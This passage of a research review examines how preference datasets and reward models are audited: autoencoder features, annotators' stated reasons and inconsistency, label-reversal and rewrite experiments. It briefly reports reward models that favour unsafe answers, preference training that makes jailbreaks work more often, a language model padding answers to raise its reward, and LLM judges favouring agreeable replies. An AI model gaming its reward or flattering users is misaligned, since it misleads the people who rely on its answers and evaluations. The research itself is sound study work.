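Here a is the annotator, βⱼ is the average effect and τⱼ is the spread between annotators. Using prose instead of lists had by far the largest spread (βⱼ = −0.37, τⱼ = 0.42), and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred prose. For sustainability (βⱼ = −0.28, τⱼ = 0.22), the same assumption implies that about 10% favoured it. The overall win rate of 26% for prose therefore doesn't mean each person chose it about a quarter of the time.

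The researchers used this to adapt predictions to individuals. Adjusting only the coefficient for prose, based on 16 of a person's conversations, improved predictions of that person's other choices by about 1.1% over a model with the same coefficients for everyone. The gain is small, but a developer can adapt formatting this way without also adapting to the user's politics.

### How much the features capture

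A logistic regression on the 32 features had an average AUC of 0.672 across five datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the full text. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features therefore account for roughly two thirds of the reward model's gain over chance, though the share varies widely between datasets.

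Most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied. A regression on the full embedding differences averaged about 0.703, which is 0.063 below the reward model and only 0.031 above the 32 features. Better embeddings, or a predictor that combines attributes in more complex ways, would probably help more than adding features.

The method also mostly ignores the prompt, because the embeddings cover only the responses. Adding information about how the prompt and response relate raised the AUC of embedding-based predictions by less than 0.01 on average, but from 0.647 to 0.674 in HH-RLHF. That dataset mixes ordinary questions with attempts to provoke harmful answers, so whether a refusal is good depends heavily on the request.

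Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated 47 features that predicted the choice in five datasets. By majority vote, they judged all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. They rated only the descriptions, so a clear and plausible description could score well even if it fit its feature poorly. Movva and colleagues also compared features with the reasons that Community Alignment's annotators had written, and found more matches than chance would produce.

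### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

Movva and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) on five of the datasets and took the ten strongest features from each method. They fitted a regression on each method's features alone, then one on both sets together. The table shows how many features significantly predicted the choice after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Autoencoder, alone | ICAI, alone | Autoencoder, joint | ICAI, joint |
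|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

Varied features do better in the regressions, because two features that mean nearly the same thing explain many of the same choices. That partly explains ICAI's lower count, since its principles tend to be general and overlapping. In Chatbot Arena, for instance, it produced a principle favouring answers that address the request "with creativity and clarity", but missed the preferences for Markdown formatting and against refusals. In Community Alignment, it missed the results for sustainability and luxury.

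ICAI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four from the autoencoder. Three of the autoencoder's features on this dataset use slightly different words to describe helping with harmful or unethical requests. Splitting an attribute into several features may be a disadvantage when that attribute dominates the dataset.

The comparison also doesn't separate how well each method finds attributes from how well it measures them. ICAI's values come from a language model that reads each principle and applies it to the responses. The autoencoder's values come directly from the embeddings and may contain information that the descriptions leave out, possibly a good deal of it, given their average fidelity of 0.33. A fairer test of what people learn from the two lists would have the same LLM annotator score the responses against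 both sets of descriptions.

In the ICLR version, Movva and colleagues add that there are other ways to judge such methods besides counting significant features, and they call the two methods complementary. The joint regression supports this, since 21 of ICAI's principles predicted choices even after accounting for the autoencoder's features.

### Features from inside a language model

Other researchers train autoencoders on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, instead of on embedding differences. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses the features these autoencoders learn to test, before any preference training, which concepts separate chosen from rejected responses. The paper applies this test to Dolci, an open preference dataset, and finds that training on Dolci made prompts designed to get around a model's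 safety training (jailbreaks) work more often.

This approach may better predict what a particular model will learn, because the features come from a model's own representations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says its viewer for the Dolci results shows which groups of features preference training is most likely to change. The viewer splits the data in half and marks a difference as robust if it has the same sign in both halves. This check is weak on its own, because the halves would agree about half the time even if there were no real difference.

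*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model. One of its features responds to calculations and programming, and another to privacy and respectful communication. These features show what the reward model can represent when it scores a response. The model can have a feature for an attribute that never differs between the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair, because it may have learned that attribute from other text.

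Any single discovery method will probably miss some features. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) pool an earlier autoencoder method with three others to find the criteria behind human judgments of creative and professional work. They also estimate how much the criteria that all four methods missed would add.

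## Annotators' stated priorities and reasons

An attribute can predict which response people choose without being the reason they would give. Someone may say they want accurate answers and then usually pick the longer response, perhaps because length makes an answer look well informed. To compare an audit's attributes with people's own accounts, researchers need data on both.

The PRISM dataset records participants' stated priorities and the reasons for their choices. Before talking to any model, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important different attributes of AI responses were to them. After each conversation, they rated their favourite opening response on seven of these attributes, rated how much each one mattered to their choice, and wrote comments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these accounts with the scores that 1,396 participants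 gave to 29,347 opening responses.

### What the scores rewarded

Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven are text proxies, simple measurements meant to stand in for the seven attributes in the survey. The other five, including length, correspond to nothing in the survey. A regression then estimated how each feature relates to the score:

score = conversation + model + position + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + error

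Each conversation has its own constant, so the regression compares responses that one person scored after the same prompt. The next two terms control for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. Each x is measured in within-conversation standard deviations, so β is the difference in score, on a 100-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature.

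The last column of the table shows how strongly each proxy was associated with participants' own ratings of the attribute it stands for, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect association.

| Feature | Survey attribute | Points per standard deviation | Association with perceived attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm of word count) | none | +5.56 | – |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 | 0.01 |
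| Refusal or "as an AI" phrases | none | −2.14 | – |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 | – |
| Few defects, such as cut-off sentences | Fluency | +1.58 | 0.09 |
| Similarity to the user's self-description | Values | +0.83 | 0.02 |
| Phrases such as "on the other hand" | Diversity of viewpoints | +0.65 | 0.08 |
| Numbers and names per 100 words | Factuality | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Positive sentiment | none | +0.19 | – |
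| Praise or validation phrases | none | +0.09 | – |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | +0.05 | −0.01 |

Length had the largest effect, although the models had instructions to stay within 50 words. The median response had 57 words, so we can't tell from this result whether the same people would prefer 700 words to 400. In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, length still added 1.84 points.

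The model and position terms alone explained 19.5% of the variance in scores within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Models evidently differ in ways that people notice but these features don't measure.

The weights also depend on the request. In conversations about controversial topics, length was worth 1.68 points more than in unguided ones, and the penalty for refusal phrases was 1.18 points smaller. Participants may well accept a disclaimer in an answer about abortion that would annoy them in a recipe.

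### Cues and perceived qualities

Chen and colleagues interpret these results using the lens model of judgment, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond described in 1955. In this model, people can't observe a quality such as factual accuracy directly, so they infer it from cues they can see. For example, a reader who doesn't know the rules of geocaching can't check an answer about them, but can see that it is detailed and clearly laid out.

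Participants' ratings fit this account. Perceived factuality was more closely associated with length (0.09) than with numbers and names (0.01), and perceived helpfulness was most closely associated with lists and headings (0.07). These associations are small, partly because participants rated only the response they had liked best, and those ratings were mostly high.

Longer answers may also contain more facts. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the responses were accurate, so their results can't show whether readers were misled by length or correctly noticed more information.

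### Three measurements of the same attribute

If stated priorities describe what people reward, participants who care more about an attribute should give it more weight in their scores. The regression can test this by letting the weight vary between people:

weight of attribute k for participant i = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Sᵢₖ is how important participant i said attribute k was, relative to that person's other priorities. Absolute ratings would be less informative, since the average ratings for helpfulness, factuality and fluency were all between 86 and 90. A positive γₖ means stated priorities and scores match.

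Chen and colleagues estimated γ with three measurements of each attribute:

- The text proxy is the single feature in the table above, such as numbers and names for factuality.
- The lens composite combines all twelve features, weighted by how well each predicts perceived performance on the attribute. Length therefore counts towards factuality if longer answers seem more factual.
- The perceived profile is other participants' average rating of the model that wrote the response. If they found a model's chosen responses factual, all of its responses get a high score for factuality.

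They fitted the composites and profiles on half the participants and tested them on the other half. The table shows the average γ across the seven attributes.

| Measurement | Average γ, all three together | Standard error | Average γ, each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Lens composite | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Perceived profile | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

When attributes are measured with text proxies, people's stated priorities appear unrelated to their scores. With perceived profiles, the two clearly match, though the effect is small, at less than one point of score per standard deviation of priority. The difference between the two measurements is statistically significant. The lens composite falls between them and can't be reliably distinguished from either.

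General quality doesn't seem to explain the match, even though the seven profiles are highly correlated (0.92 on average). If people with strong priorities simply liked good models more, γ would be similar whichever attribute's profile was used. But when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average γ fell to −0.06. After they removed each model's overall perceived quality, γ was 0.29, with a standard error of 0.08.

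The profiles may do better because they are closer to what participants mean by words such as "factual", or just because averaging over many people removes noise and makes them more reliable. The lens composites predicted new participants' perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12, so they are a weak test of whether cues in the text can substitute for a perceived quality. The comparison of the three measurements was also exploratory, because the researchers added it after writing their analysis plan.

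Perceived profiles are of limited use for auditing preference pairs because they score the model rather than the response. When one model wrote both responses, as in Community Alignment, both get the same score.

The result still matters for audits because it shows how much a finding about factuality depends on how factuality is measured. An auditor who measured it by counting numbers and names would conclude that PRISM's participants were indifferent to facts or slightly disliked them. In Feedback Forensics, Gemini judged which response was more factually correct, and participants chose that response in 76% of the PRISM pairs that differed in correctness. Both measures are labelled "factuality", but they describe different properties of the text. Chen and colleagues did not test judgments by a language model. Such judgments may match people's perceptions more closely than a count does, and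 may also share people's halo effects.

### Requests for shorter or longer answers

The survey had no question about length, but some participants raised it in their comments. Phrase-matching rules matched at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer or more detailed answers from 24%.

These requests predicted behaviour in other conversations. For each participant, Chen and colleagues took the share of other conversations with a request for shorter answers and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. An increase from 0 to 1 on this measure was associated with a 6.16-point decrease in the weight on length. Someone who asked for brevity in one of five other conversations would have a weight of roughly 4.3 instead of 5.6. Requests made only in earlier conversations also predicted the weight, so the association doesn't depend on people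 explaining scores they had already given.

By contrast, participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about how much they rewarded length, and people who want "factual" answers differ in how long they want those answers to be.

Unexpectedly, a request had no detectable association with the weight on length in the same conversation. One possible reason is that the comments cover the whole conversation, while the scores come from its opening turn. The rules also missed most requests. In an independent coder's check, about three quarters of the requests the rules flagged were real, but the rules found only around a fifth of all requests.

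Even the informative comments hardly helped predict individual choices. A regression with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. Adding a participant's comments from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while adding stated priorities as weights on the text features lowered it by 0.23 points. A more flexible model with no personal information improved on the regression by 1.11 points. Participants had a median of six conversations each, which provided little data for learning any one person's taste.

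### Reasons given after the choice

An annotator's reason for a particular choice might be more informative than a general priority. PRISM's participants rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was factual". Chen and colleagues found that these ratings had an association of 0.03 with the text proxy for the same attribute and 0.55 with participants' perceptions of that attribute.

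A participant who says they chose a response for its facts usually did see it as factual. It is less clear whether that perception led to the choice, because participants rated the perception and the reason at the same time, after the conversation, and in similar words. People can give sincere explanations that miss what influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that such explanations often come from plausible theories about what ought to have mattered. A constitution built from stated reasons may therefore reflect what participants think should matter rather than what influenced their choices.

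Written reasons can also help check attributes that a method found without them. In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in their own words. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these explained pairs and had GPT-5 judge whether the explanation mentioned any of the four autoencoder features active in the pair. For example, one annotator picked a bike route because the list format made it easier to follow, which matches a feature for lists.

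At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random features that were inactive in the pair. (The paper's chart caption gives 59.9% and 33.7%.) The gap shows that the features often concern things annotators noticed. However, the 33.3% rate for random features shows that a broad feature, such as giving practical suggestions, can easily match by chance.

The researchers told GPT-5 to ignore direction, so a match shows only that the feature and the annotator's explanation share a topic. For example, a feature that describes leaving out sustainability matches the explanation of an annotator who praised a response for mentioning it. A feature can therefore match even if it had no effect on anyone's choice.

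The 40% of explanations without a match are also ambiguous. Many explanations are brief, and some may mention attributes that the 32 features don't cover. Others may leave out what influenced the annotator, in which case the feature could correctly identify an influence that the explanation omits.

### Annotators without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preferences to report, although all these comparisons assume that they do. They start from Converse's 1964 survey finding that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were barely related. People with no opinion may answer just to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

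Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 cases reflected no preference, 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot, 4 came from a misunderstanding of the task, and 1 reflected a real but unsettled view.

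This classification depends on their judgment of what people could plausibly care about. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as reflecting no preference, because they could think of none. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 44 don't measure how often people score the same response consistently.

Their broader figures are harder to interpret. They report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. But in their main count, only 136 of 683 pairs (20%) have conflicting scores, and in at least 70 of those 136 the responses were not identical. An appendix gives 55%, from a pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM's opening turns contain roughly 40,000 pairs of different responses to the same prompt, so the larger pool may consist mostly of these. If so, the 55% largely reflects people giving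 different scores to different responses, which is not inconsistent.

Inconsistent scores also don't necessarily produce inconsistent preference pairs. An annotator who uses the top of the slider one day and the middle the next will give the same response different scores, but may still rank it above the same alternatives, because a shift that affects both scores in a pair equally doesn't change which is higher.

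### Harm labels that flip

PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts.

The researchers measured inconsistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and comparing how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts rated by the same person. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for instructions looks less consistent than one who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95.

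This could help explain why the "consistent" half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. These annotators may have firmer views, or may distinguish less between prompts on a dangerous subject. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. If the halves are the same size, keeping only the consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

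The 18.6% figure may overstate how many verdicts change when inconsistent annotators are filtered out. To get majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. If PluriHarms has about 150 prompts, those 28 flips are about 18.7% of them, so the published figure probably combines both comparisons, and filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11%. Some verdicts would also flip between any two groups of five, so a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many flips are due to inconsistency.

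A more direct test used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that, in the researchers' view, asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request to maximise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The second wording may sound more like ordinary engineering, and annotators rated it 15 points less harmful on average, which suggests that wording influenced them. However, both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so this effect would not favour either one.

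Other evidence from PRISM suggests that its scores aren't mostly arbitrary. If they were, Chen and colleagues' regression could not have ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues also found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23 (in units of each person's own spread of scores). If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers. But the weights varied just as much between conversations as between people, which fits the idea that many preferences depend on the occasion.

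### What a model learns from unsettled labels

Someone who audits a dataset to predict what a reward model will learn could reply that it doesn't matter whether the annotators had settled preferences, because the model learns from the labels, whatever produced them. Movva and colleagues similarly point out that a model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, even if the feature never influenced an annotator.

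This reply is right about training, but what the model learns depends on how annotators without settled preferences choose. If they choose at random, they only dilute the other annotators' preferences, much as an LLM annotator's random errors do. Win rates then move towards 50% but stay on the same side of it.

The outcome is worse if people without a firm view fall back on an easy cue such as length. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ in length. In 600 of them, annotators judge the content and choose the longer response half the time. In the other 400, they have no firm view and choose the longer response 280 times. Overall, the longer response wins 580 times, and a reward model with length as its only feature gives length a weight of ln(580/420), or about +0.32. An audit that finds a preference for length correctly describes what the model will learn, but it doesn't show that people value length,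 since those who had a view were indifferent to it.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model of noise isn't enough, because labels that reflect no opinion need a different remedy from labels that depend on wording. Developers could drop the first kind and redesign the question for the second. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting labels this way improves a reward model.

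One proposal is to show each annotator 5–8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. In preference data, this would let an auditor calculate an attribute's win rate separately for pairs that annotators judged the same way twice and pairs on which they changed their minds. If longer responses won only in the first judgments of pairs on which annotators changed their minds, length would look more like a fallback than something they wanted.

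## Experiments that change labels or attributes

Most of the methods so far compare existing responses with existing labels. They can show that an attribute predicts the choice, but not that it caused the choice.

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs in which one response is longer than the other. They ignore length and choose the more complete response 75% of the time. Longer responses usually cover more, so the longer response is also the more complete one in 800 pairs.

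| | Pairs | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is more complete | 800 | 600 |
| Shorter response is more complete | 200 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 650 |

An audit of length alone would show that longer responses win 65% of the time, even though no annotator cared about length. Completeness is a confounder here because it influences annotators' choices and longer responses tend to be more complete.

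A regression on both length and completeness solves the problem if the auditor thinks to include completeness and can measure it well. With perfect measurements, completeness gets a weight of 1.10 and length a weight of zero. But if an LLM annotator picks the wrong response as more complete in a random fifth of pairs, the same regression gives both attributes a weight of 0.47. Length gets this weight because it carries information about completeness that the annotator's labels miss.

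### Influence on annotators and influence on the model

"Does length matter?" can be a question about the annotators or about the reward model. Someone studying what people value wants to know whether annotators would have chosen differently if a response had been shorter with the same content. A developer may care more about whether the trained reward model's score would rise if a response became longer.

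In the example, length had no influence on the annotators. A reward model that recognised completeness perfectly would also ignore length, but one that recognised it only as well as the error-prone LLM annotator would reward length. A language model trained on that reward model's scores could then raise them by padding its answers. Conversely, factual accuracy may influence annotators who check the facts, but a small reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones won't learn to reward accuracy from their choices.

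To test whether an attribute influences annotators, researchers have to change it in a response and show people both versions. To test whether it influences the model, they can either change the labels and retrain, or change the responses and see how a trained reward model scores them.

### Reversing votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues changed the labels on pairs involving refusals, which Chatbot Arena's voters tended to reject. They took the pairs with the largest values on their autoencoder's refusal feature, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the resulting data. They then tested the model on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, where guessing gets 25% of the safety questions right.

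The reward model trained on the original labels got only 8.9% right, which is far enough below chance to mean that it systematically favoured unsafe responses. Accuracy rose as the researchers reversed more labels, and reached 46.2% with 1,000 reversed. On the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction-following, accuracy stayed within the 95% confidence interval of the model trained on the original labels.

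The prompts and responses stayed the same throughout, so the labels probably explain the change. As the audit had implied, training on these votes made a reward model favour unsafe answers. Noise doesn't explain the change well, because random label errors could raise a score of 8.9% towards 25% but not well past it.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that voters rejected these responses because they were refusals. The researchers reversed the votes without testing what had caused them.

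The result also doesn't show that finding these pairs required an autoencoder. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" might have found many of the same pairs, and reversing 1,000 labels chosen that way would be a useful comparison. The safety score could also be higher partly because the reward model now scores refusals too highly. The harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues used would help check this.

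Movva and colleagues also recalculated Chatbot Arena's ranking of language models after reversing labels in this way. The Elo scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of match-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ranking depends considerably on how people voted on refusals, though these results don't show which ranking is better.

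### Rewriting each response twice

Editing responses shows which attributes a trained reward model rewards. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite responses, changing one attribute and nothing else. Comparing the average scores of existing responses with and without the attribute would bring back confounding. For instance, if negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the difference in average score reflects both sentiment and spelling.

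GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a response, whichever attribute it is asked to change. Comparing the original response with the rewrite therefore measures the effects of the attribute and the corrections together. To avoid this, Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite its first rewrite to restore the original attribute, and then compare the two rewrites.

They tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that should not matter to a reward model: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The scores for one review were:

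| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see smoe…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see some…") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite ("It was great to see some…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero. Across the dataset, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites became more biased as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

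The method depends on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of separate parts:

score = g(attribute, unchanged qualities) + h(side effects)

The other is that the side effects are the same on average whether GPT-4o adds the attribute or removes it. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the side effects present in the first and second rewrites, the difference for a response that originally had the attribute is

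[g(with) + h(s₂)] − [g(without) + h(s₁)]

The two h terms then cancel on average, leaving g(with) − g(without), the effect of the attribute.

For several leading reward models, double rewrites gave much smaller estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than simple averages did, and larger estimated effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of how researchers measured it. In one example, the score of a short, carelessly typed answer about the history of shooting games rose from 0.1167 to 0.1546 when GPT-4o lengthened it. The score fell only to 0.1474 when GPT-4o shortened the answer again, so most of the initial gain apparently came from tidier writing.

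The same concern applies to the correlations between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues reported, because the longer responses to a prompt may also be tidier or more complete.

### People and reward models on the same rewrites

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed rewritten pairs to both people and reward models. They used Reber's double rewriting to make about 100 pairs for each of five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. Three people judged each pair. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, whose questions were about language-processing research.

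The table shows how often the response with more of the attribute won. The reward model figures are averages over four models, all trained on Skywork, a collection of preference datasets. The last column comes from 2,500 of Skywork's training pairs.

| Attribute | Reward models | People | Chosen in training pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 65.5% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | – |
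| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | – |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 54.4% |
| Agreement | slightly below people | about 50% | – |

The gaps for length and jargon are about 26 points, and the human percentages have standard errors of 4 to 5 points, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. On average across the five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon, they disagreed on more than half, compared with the roughly 49% expected if their choices were unrelated to people's.

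Some of this disagreement reflects uncertainty about what people preferred. The published agreement rate for length implies that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of pairs. Three judges choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, though these judges could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with such narrow majorities.

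Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn small imbalances in the training data into much stronger preferences. Their figures offer limited support for this:

- Structure had the clearest imbalance in the training data, but people liked the structured rewrites as often as the reward models did, so there is no overall gap to explain.
- For jargon, the reward models' 47.5% is lower than the 54.4% in the training labels. The gap exists because the new judges disliked jargon much more than the training labels would suggest. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an attribute is more noticeable when little else differs. The 54.4% would also be within two standard errors of 50% if fewer than about 500 training pairs differed in jargon.
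- For length and vagueness, the correlations between attribute and choice in the training data were similar to those in people's choices on the rewrites, which went against both attributes. A simple imbalance in favour of long or vague answers therefore can't explain why the reward models preferred them.

The measure can also make a weak preference look strong, because it counts how often the score rises, not by how much. If two responses differed only in structure, a reward model with even a tiny positive weight on structure would favour the structured one every time. The increase from 65.5% in ordinary pairs to 89.5% in rewritten ones therefore doesn't necessarily indicate amplification.

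Some of a reward model's biases may come from the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models and traced differences in the values they reward to the underlying models. An audit of preference labels alone would miss such biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained further on pairs in which jargon-heavy or vague responses were rejected, which reduced the preference for jargon by 26 points and for vagueness by 30. This doesn't show that the original labels caused those preferences, because new labels can reduce a bias that came from elsewhere. A more direct test would be to change the original labels, train from the same starting model, and score the rewritten pairs again.

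When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose between the responses, they preferred the more agreeable one about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Studies that use language models in place of human judges could therefore overstate how much people like agreement.

### Side effects of rewriting

Double rewriting cancels side effects that occur whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, such as corrected typos, but not changes that appear when the attribute is added and disappear when it is removed.

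Changing a response's length also changes other attributes, because a longer response has to contain something more. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' illustrations, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, and uses phrases such as "muscular fortification". It differs in information, jargon and hedging as well as length, so someone may reject it for the jargon or choose it for the advice about 30 minutes a day.

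Rewriting a response to change its sentiment can also change its factual claims. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o made a response negative by changing what a criminal justice degree prepares people to do into what it does not prepare them to do. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. Comparing the rewrites attributes the whole difference to sentiment, but the reward model might have scored the negative version lower because it was factually wrong.

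Mistakes in the instructions can have similar effects. In the appendix to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the prompt listed for removing structure instead says to remove language that agrees with the user. This may only be a printing error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the supposedly unstructured responses could still contain lists, and the structure result would be hard to interpret.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, try to limit side effects by using rewriters from three companies and avoiding attributes that require major edits. If the score changes in the same way with all three rewriters, a quirk of one rewriter is less likely to be the cause. But any rewriter asked for a longer answer will probably add content, so agreement between them doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the added content.

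They also found that the effect of an attribute depends on the prompts. Adding a list to a response changed scores from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, by 0.02 points on average across a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. An experiment on one type of prompt can therefore contradict an audit of another type even if both are correct.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a proposed explanation of a reward model's choice by adding the named attribute and by removing it, and checks whether the score moves as predicted each time. Using both tests catches some errors. If the score rises only because the rewriter tidies the text, it will rise in both tests, and the explanation will fail one. An explanation based on length could still pass both, even if the score changes because of the extra information that longer responses contain.

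Small, mechanical edits avoid much of this difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words instead of one. The words are identical, so added information can't be the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for human judges, almost always preferred normal spacing. Few annotators are likely to have wanted triple spaces, so the spacing probably influences the model without having influenced the people who labelled its training data. An audit of the preference pairs might miss this attribute if few of them contained unusual spacing.

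Even a small edit can change more than one attribute. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tests whether a reward model is sensitive to correctness by replacing only the final answer in a mathematical solution. Its reward model, CausalRM, generally gave lower scores when a wrong answer replaced a correct one, and higher scores when a correct answer replaced a wrong one. Putting a wrong answer after sound working also makes the solution inconsistent, so the lower scores could reflect either problem. The higher scores are better evidence that CausalRM responds to correctness, because putting a correct answer after working that led to a wrong one usually makes the solution inconsistent too.

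## Statistical limits on what an audit can find

One way to judge whether a list of attributes is complete is to check how well it predicts the labels, but this check can miss the absence of rare attributes because prediction depends mostly on common ones. A list of a few dozen attributes could predict people's choices as well as a reward model that reads the full text and still leave out many rare attributes.

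### How much the attributes predict

Movva and colleagues compared a fine-tuned reward model with two regressions, one on the full embedding differences and one on the autoencoder's 32 features. The table shows the AUC of each. The last column divides the 32-feature regression's gain over chance (an AUC of 0.5) by the reward model's gain.

| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | 32 features | Features' share of the gain |
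|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

These shares depend on the reward model as much as on the features. The features predict Reddit's labels better than Chatbot Arena's, but their share is lower on Reddit because the reward model is so much more accurate there. On Chatbot Arena, the features predict almost as well as the reward model, which isn't very accurate. Arena's votes may be too inconsistent for any model to predict well, or a stronger reward model might predict them better. A larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, generally did no better, which favours the first explanation.

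The regression also seems to use all 32 features, including those whose descriptions failed the fidelity test. The published lists have only 22 features for Chatbot Arena and 24 for HH-RLHF, so the listed features probably explain smaller shares than these.

### Two very different results for HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 score 23 features, which predicted 71.3% of choices in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. A reward model predicted about 72%, so the features achieved 97% of its gain over chance. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 84% to 110% for that share. The 72% is also a rounded figure from an earlier paper and was not measured on the same 1,000 pairs. Even 84% is far above the autoencoder's 30%.

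The use of accuracy in one study and AUC in the other explains almost none of this. If the predictor's scores follow two normal curves with the same spread, one for each label and mirrored around zero, then

accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

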